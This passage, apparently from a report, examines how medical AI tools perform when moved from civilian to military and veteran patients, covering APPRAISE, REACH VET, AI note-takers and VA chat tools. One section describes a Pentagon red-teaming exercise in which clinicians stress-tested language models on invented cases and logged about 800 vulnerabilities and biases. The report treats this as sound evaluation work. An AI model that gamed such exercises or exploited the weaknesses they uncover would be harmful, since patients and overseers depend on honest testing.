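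Simulating more casualties would not close the gap between simulated and real ones. If the equations mispredict how a given pulse and blood pressure will change over the next hour, the result is a concept shift, and a network trained on more simulated data would only learn the same error more precisely.

### APPRAISE on real patients

APPRAISE avoids this problem because its training data came from people. It runs on a phone, receives pulse and blood pressure from a monitor, and uses linear regression to rate the risk of hemorrhage as low, average or high.

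Lagasse (2024) reports in *VITAL SIGNS* that the group collected data from 2,688 patients in Houston and Boston and excluded 1,029 of them. *APPRAISE-HRI* (2023) states that 198 of the remaining 1,659 had hemorrhages. The military research foundation HJF, which helped develop the tool, describes the training patients as civilians.

The external validation covered 5,895 other patients from eight transport services and one emergency department. These are the results for each patient's first rating, as reported in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summary that the consultancy Innolitics republished.

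| Rating | Hemorrhage | No hemorrhage | Share with hemorrhage | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 | 1,347 | 1.8% | 0.18 |
| Average | 257 | 3,631 | 6.6% | 0.70 |
| High | 261 | 374 | 41% | 6.88 |
| All | 543 | 5,352 | 9.2% | |

The tool's first rating was high for 48% of patients with hemorrhages and 7% of the others. The ratio of these two rates, called the likelihood ratio, is 6.88. The tool is therefore useful, but its first rating was low or average for just over half of the bleeding patients. Treating the three ratings as a score gives an AUROC of about 0.75.

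This is good evidence for civilian use. The ratio for a high rating had been 5.75 in the development study, so performance held up in new patients. An independent statistician analyzed blinded data from nine American sites, according to *APPRAISE Lands Publication in New England's Top Medical Journal* (2025), a news release from the Army's medical research command (MRDC).

None of these accounts mentions a combat casualty among the test patients, who were between 18 and 90 years old. The FDA nevertheless cleared the tool in April 2024 for screening US service members. Its rules for such devices require test data that represent the intended users' patients. According to the summary, the tool identified hemorrhage less consistently in people with penetrating injuries, mainly because the data included few such patients. In the British military registry, 82% of casualties had penetrating injuries.

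A different prevalence of hemorrhage would also change what the ratings mean. If 30% of combat casualties had hemorrhages and the likelihood ratios stayed the same, 75% of those rated high and 7% of those rated low would have one. A medic who treated "low" as safe would be wrong about one in 14 of the casualties rated low, compared with one in 55 in the validation study.

### What a fair test would compare

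A fair test of the simulation would use combat casualties whose vital signs were on record minute by minute, before and after a known transfusion. Researchers could then compare four predictions for the same people:

- the network trained on simulated casualties
- the same network trained on civilians
- a version trained on simulated casualties and then fine-tuned on civilians
- a simple assumption that the vital signs will stay as they are

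Simulation is worth the effort only if the first or third prediction is better than the second. If the first is no better than the fourth, the network has learned nothing useful about these patients from simulation alone.

The group could start with APPRAISE's civilian data, 540 hours of recordings that average only about 20 minutes per patient. The network needs ten minutes as input, which leaves about ten for checking a typical prediction. Pulse errors as large as those in pigs would probably still be obvious within a few dozen patients.

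Testing how an AI allocates blood is harder because doctors give more blood to patients in worse condition, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients could make transfusion look harmful. An easier first check is to simulate the test casualties with a different set of equations. If the AI's advantage disappears, it depended on the original equations. Researchers should also compare the AI with a rule designed for shortages, and count estimated deaths as well as normal readings.

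APPRAISE needs a simpler test, on combat casualties, with separate results for penetrating wounds. The test should compare APPRAISE with the shock index, because the index needs only pulse and systolic pressure and has already predicted transfusions well in American combat casualties.

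## Expert red-teaming and experience with systems in use

A benchmark or registry study measures only the failures its designers thought to look for. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, can uncover others. Systems already in use can also supply evidence if someone records their errors.

### The Pentagon exercise

In the autumn of 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise on language models for military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts volunteered, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes biases that could impact the military's healthcare system*. The volunteers came from the armed forces, the Defense Health Agency and the military's medical university. They used invented cases to test how three popular models summarized clinical notes and gave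 medical advice. The organizers hid the models' names to prevent bias. In January 2025 the Pentagon announced that the testers had logged over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

Few other details are public. A spokesperson mentioned biases "related to demographics" but gave no examples. The official account, the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine*, repeats the totals but does not break them down by model, task or severity.

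An exercise like this is good at finding kinds of failure that nobody had listed. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) explain Humane Intelligence's method in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, using three other exercises, one of which enrolled 457 members of the public. They argue that developers' testers tend to favor the developers' categories of harm, and that general lists of harms are hard to apply in a setting with its own norms and vocabulary. Testers from that setting can catch failures that those categories and lists miss. For example, an Army medic would notice if a summary misread "PFC" (prolonged field care) as a soldier's rank, but a civilian tester might not.

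The count of 800 findings doesn't show how often the models fail, because the published accounts omit how many answers the testers examined. The 200 testers would have logged one finding for every five answers if each examined 20 answers, but one for every 50 if each examined 200. Several testers may also have logged the same problem, and people looking for faults find more of them than ordinary users do.

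The count also doesn't show whether the same problems would be as common for civilians. A model that rates chest pain as less serious in women would do so in any hospital, military or civilian. To isolate the effect of the population, testers could write each case twice, once about a service member and once about a civilian with the same condition. Errors that appeared only in the military version would suggest a population shift. Testers would need to run each version several times because a language model's answers vary between attempts.

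The organizers could also estimate how many kinds of failure the testers missed. Suppose they split the testers into groups A and B, which find 60 and 50 kinds of failure, with 40 in common. Group B found two-thirds of the kinds that group A found, so its 50 are probably about two-thirds of all kinds, which would make the total about 75. The two groups together found 70, so they missed about five. The true number missed is probably higher, because both groups tend to miss failures that are hard to notice.

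The Pentagon planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for testing future products, and to write a playbook for similar exercises elsewhere in the department. A fixed set of questions would at least provide the missing total needed to calculate an error rate. The datasets would also need some questions that the three models answered well. Otherwise, a new model could look better than the old ones only because its weaknesses were different. A later policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, still describes the Defense Department as lacking standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks.

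### What the Veterans Affairs inventory covers

Most federal agencies must publish a list of their uses of AI. The VA's 2025 inventory has 367 entries, 215 of them "high-impact", according to *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026). AI is high-impact if it is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people, such as decisions about their diagnosis or treatment. A breakdown by the trade news site MeriTalk shows that the department uses less AI than the total suggests.

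| Stage | Entries |
|---|---|
| In use | 138 |
| Pilot | 21 |
| Development or purchase | 136 |
| Retired | 72 |

Of the 159 systems in use or on trial, 107 are medical. For high-impact systems in use, the inventory records whether the department completed steps such as testing before deployment, an impact assessment and an independent review. But a completed test may not have involved veterans. Some entries include accuracy figures, while others have little more than a description of the system's purpose.

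In *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025), a VA spokesperson says that many of the tools are FDA-cleared devices that had the same testing as devices used elsewhere. That testing is reassuring about their general quality, but it doesn't show that they work as well on VA patients, who are mostly older men.

Some entries report benefits, including one for a device that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during a colonoscopy. MeriTalk reports a 21% increase in the odds of finding one, or about four percentage points. In the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the department's chief AI officer described this as a 21% increase in detection rates, which is a larger effect. If doctors found adenomas in 30% of patients without the device, a 21% increase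 in the odds would raise that to 34%, a relative increase of 14%. Results from the department's own clinics, with a comparison group, would be the most useful evidence an inventory could contain.

The inventory doesn't list the reasons the department retired 72 systems, so readers can't tell a system that failed on veterans from one whose contract had run out.

### How REACH VET selects veterans

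The VA system with the fullest public record is REACH VET, a suicide-prevention program that began nationwide in 2017. The department built its model from veterans' records, which avoided a shift from civilians to veterans. The concern is that a model trained mostly on men may work badly for women.

In *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, McCarthy describes how the VA developed its model for predicting suicide risk. Researchers used records from 2009 to 2011 of every VA patient who died by suicide and, for comparison, 1% of those who survived each month. Their first model used 381 variables. They then used a method that drops weak predictors to cut these to 61, including recent suicide attempts, diagnoses, medications and emergency visits. Each month the model flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk, over 6,000 people. Staff contact them, review their care and help them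 write a safety plan.

Including only 1% of survivors would make the model's raw odds about 100 times too high. This matters less than it did for the civilian model tested in the Navy, because REACH VET uses only the ranking. But an error that affects one group more than another does change the ranking. If the model underestimates women's risk, some women who should be in the top 0.1% will fall below it.

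*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) applied the model to records from five months of 2018. In an average month, the model flagged 6,276 of 6.28 million patients.

| Outcome within 30 days | All patients | Flagged patients | Share of cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 179 | 3.4 | 1.9% | 0.054% |
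| Suicide or attempt | 2,236 | 325 | 14.5% | 5.2% |

Flagged patients were 19 times as likely as other patients to die by suicide, but only one in 1,850 did. The model flagged only 1.9% of the patients who died by suicide, while a perfect model with the same number of flags would have found all 179. Researchers had measured a similar rate, 2.2%, during development, so the model's age doesn't seem to explain why it missed so many.

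An evaluation that Harris and colleagues cite found that the program reduced the probability of a documented suicide attempt by 5%. But Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, compared flagged patients with those just below the cutoff, before and after the program began, and found no association between the program and suicide deaths. They estimated that the risk over 24 months was 8% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% lower to 24% higher. They calculate that detecting a 10% difference over one year would require about 1.4 million patients.

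### Women and the revised model

*V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom The Fuller Project that The Markup published in May, found that the model raised the scores of veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but had no similar term for women. The model also left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, which are both linked to suicide among women veterans. One in three women and one in 50 men report military sexual trauma to the VA. The department replied that it had considered sexual trauma, but that other variables predicted suicide better. A spokesperson later said in Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024) that the program prioritizes whoever is at highest risk, rather than men.

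Male veterans do have a higher suicide rate, so giving men higher scores isn't an error in itself. But a model trained on both sexes together can easily miss a risk factor that matters mainly for women. Suppose women account for 50 of 1,000 suicides in the training data, and a third of women have experienced a trauma that doubles their risk. About 25 of the 50 women who died would have experienced it, compared with about 17 if it had no effect. The difference is only eight deaths in 1,000, so dropping the variable would barely change the model's overall accuracy.

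Under-reporting would make the variable look even weaker. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) says anonymous surveys suggest that more than two in three women veterans have experienced military sexual trauma. If two-thirds had experienced it and half of them reported it, half of the women with a "no" in their records would also have experienced it. A trauma that doubled the risk of suicide would then appear to raise it by only a third.

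A model can flag people in a high-risk group even without a variable for that group. This model has no input for involvement with the criminal courts, yet veterans with recent involvement made up 0.8% of patients and 11.8% of those flagged. The model flagged about 18% of the suicides in this group, compared with 1.9% of suicides overall, although the 18% is based on only about 17 deaths. Other inputs presumably carried much of the same information. Depression and emergency visits might similarly help the model flag women who have experienced sexual trauma.

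Comparing the share of suicides the model flags among women with the share it flags among men would test this directly. Harris and colleagues don't report results by sex, and deaths alone would give a very uncertain answer. If women accounted for 5% of suicides, about 107 women would die by suicide in a year, and a model that flagged 1.9% of them would flag two. Suicide attempts are about 12 times as common as deaths, so they would allow a more precise comparison.

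The outcome a model predicts also affects who gets help. Dent and colleagues note that people who die by suicide are more often male than those who survive an attempt. A model that predicts deaths will therefore tend to select a higher proportion of men than one that predicts attempts. REACH VET selects patients by their risk of death, although the program's measured benefit is fewer attempts. The choice of outcome depends on the program's purpose, so accuracy tests can't settle it.

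The department introduced a revised model in June 2025.

| | Original model | REACH VET 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 2009–2011 | 2016–2019 |
| Predictors | 61 | 650 |
| Sexual trauma and partner violence | Left out | Included |
| Race and ethnicity | Included | Removed |

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* summarizes a paper on the new model, which drew on records of more than 7 million veterans. It reports that the model identifies cases better and has "equitable performance across demographic groups", but gives no figures for either. The newer data should help, because women now make up 30% of the VA's new patients. But the data end before 2021, when the suicide rate rose 24% among women veterans and 6% among men. If that change lasted, the new model may already underestimate women's risk relative to men's.

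Population shift probably contributed to the original model's weakness for women, but the published figures don't show how many women it missed because of that shift. Design choices may matter more. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor who helped refine the model, told Government Executive that applying a different model to recently hospitalized veterans would find three times as many of those who die by suicide, for the same effort (*Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, 2025).

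### The military's AI note-taker

From October 31 to December 11, 2025, the military tested software that records medical appointments and drafts the clinical notes. About 400 clinicians at four hospitals and clinics had access to it, according to the Defense Health Agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026). The clinicians reported spending much less time on notes, and patients liked having a doctor who looked at them instead of a screen. The agency began a worldwide rollout in February 2026.

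The Defense Health Agency's program page, *Ambient Listening*, describes the evaluation as a brief survey, meetings, and site visits, and calls the feedback "overwhelmingly positive". Neither page gives an error rate. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for one, because a clinician who misses a mistake in a draft has no reason to be dissatisfied.

Many of these appointments may involve little population shift. Military hospitals also treat families and retirees, and a conversation about a child's stomachache is much the same on a base as elsewhere. Military vocabulary is more likely to come up when service members describe their jobs, deployments or injuries. The trial didn't include a noisy field hospital, which would be a larger change.

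The clinician must review and sign each note, which should catch many errors. According to the Defense Health Agency's *AI Scribe technology for medical professionals reduces notetaking* (2026), one clinician who uses the software tells patients that the recording is deleted after the visit. Deletion protects privacy, but afterwards nobody can check the note against what the patient said. Any mistake the clinician overlooked stays in the record, which follows the service member to the VA. The agency could ask a small sample of patients for permission to keep their recordings until someone has checked the notes against them. Patients who refuse may have more sensitive things to discuss, so the sample might not be fully representative.

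### Chat tools for VA clinicians

The VA gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and allows their use with patients' information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026) found 135 prompts that staff had shared with colleagues. Of these, 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes or summarizing care.

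The department treats its own AI note-taker as high-impact, which triggers testing and monitoring. It didn't apply that category to the chat tools, although staff were using them for similar work. Its AI leaders compared the tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools, unlike search engines, generate new text that can go into a patient's record.

To illustrate the risk, the inspectors cite a study by Asgari and colleagues in which 1.5% of AI output in clinical notes was false or invented, and 44% of those errors were major. If that rate is per sentence and errors are evenly spread, just under a quarter of 40-sentence drafts would contain at least one major error before correction. These figures do not measure the VA's tools, and the VA's error rate could be higher because its notes may contain military terms and service histories that were absent from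 the study.

The inspectors also looked for mentions of AI in the VA's patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found none. This is very weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and the VA had no way to identify notes that AI had helped write. Someone reporting a wrong dose might choose "medication error" without knowing that a chat tool had introduced it. The Defense Health Agency shares the system, so errors by the military's AI note-taker would be just as hard to find.

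The inspectors recommended that the VA define which clinical uses are acceptable, consider the same safeguards for chat tools as for the note-taker, and add AI to its safety monitoring. The VA agreed to all three recommendations, though to the first only in principle, and set a target date of April 2027 for them.

### Population shift or ordinary error?

None of these records is enough to calculate how much harm population shift has caused. That would require knowing the cause of each error, or at least a comparable error rate for civilians. For some errors, the cause is clear from the error itself, as in these invented examples.

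| Error in an AI-written note | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| "18D", a medical sergeant, becomes "18 days" | Population shift |
| The note lists a drug that nobody mentioned | Ordinary error |
| The note omits the patient's knee pain | Could be either |

Only a comparison of error rates between civilian and military appointments can help with errors like the missing knee pain. Suppose 6% of notes from civilian appointments and 10% of notes from military appointments contain a serious error. Researchers would need to check about 720 notes from each population to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two notes from each of the 400 clinicians in the military trial would have provided enough military notes. The civilian notes should come from the same software and similar appointments, since a worse microphone or a busier clinic could also raise the error rate.

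Silent trials could provide such a comparison before clinicians rely on a tool. For tools already in use, the VA plans to add an AI category to the reporting system. That would make AI-related errors easier to count, but to separate their causes, reports would also need to include the tool's name, the original draft and a short description of what the tool got wrong.
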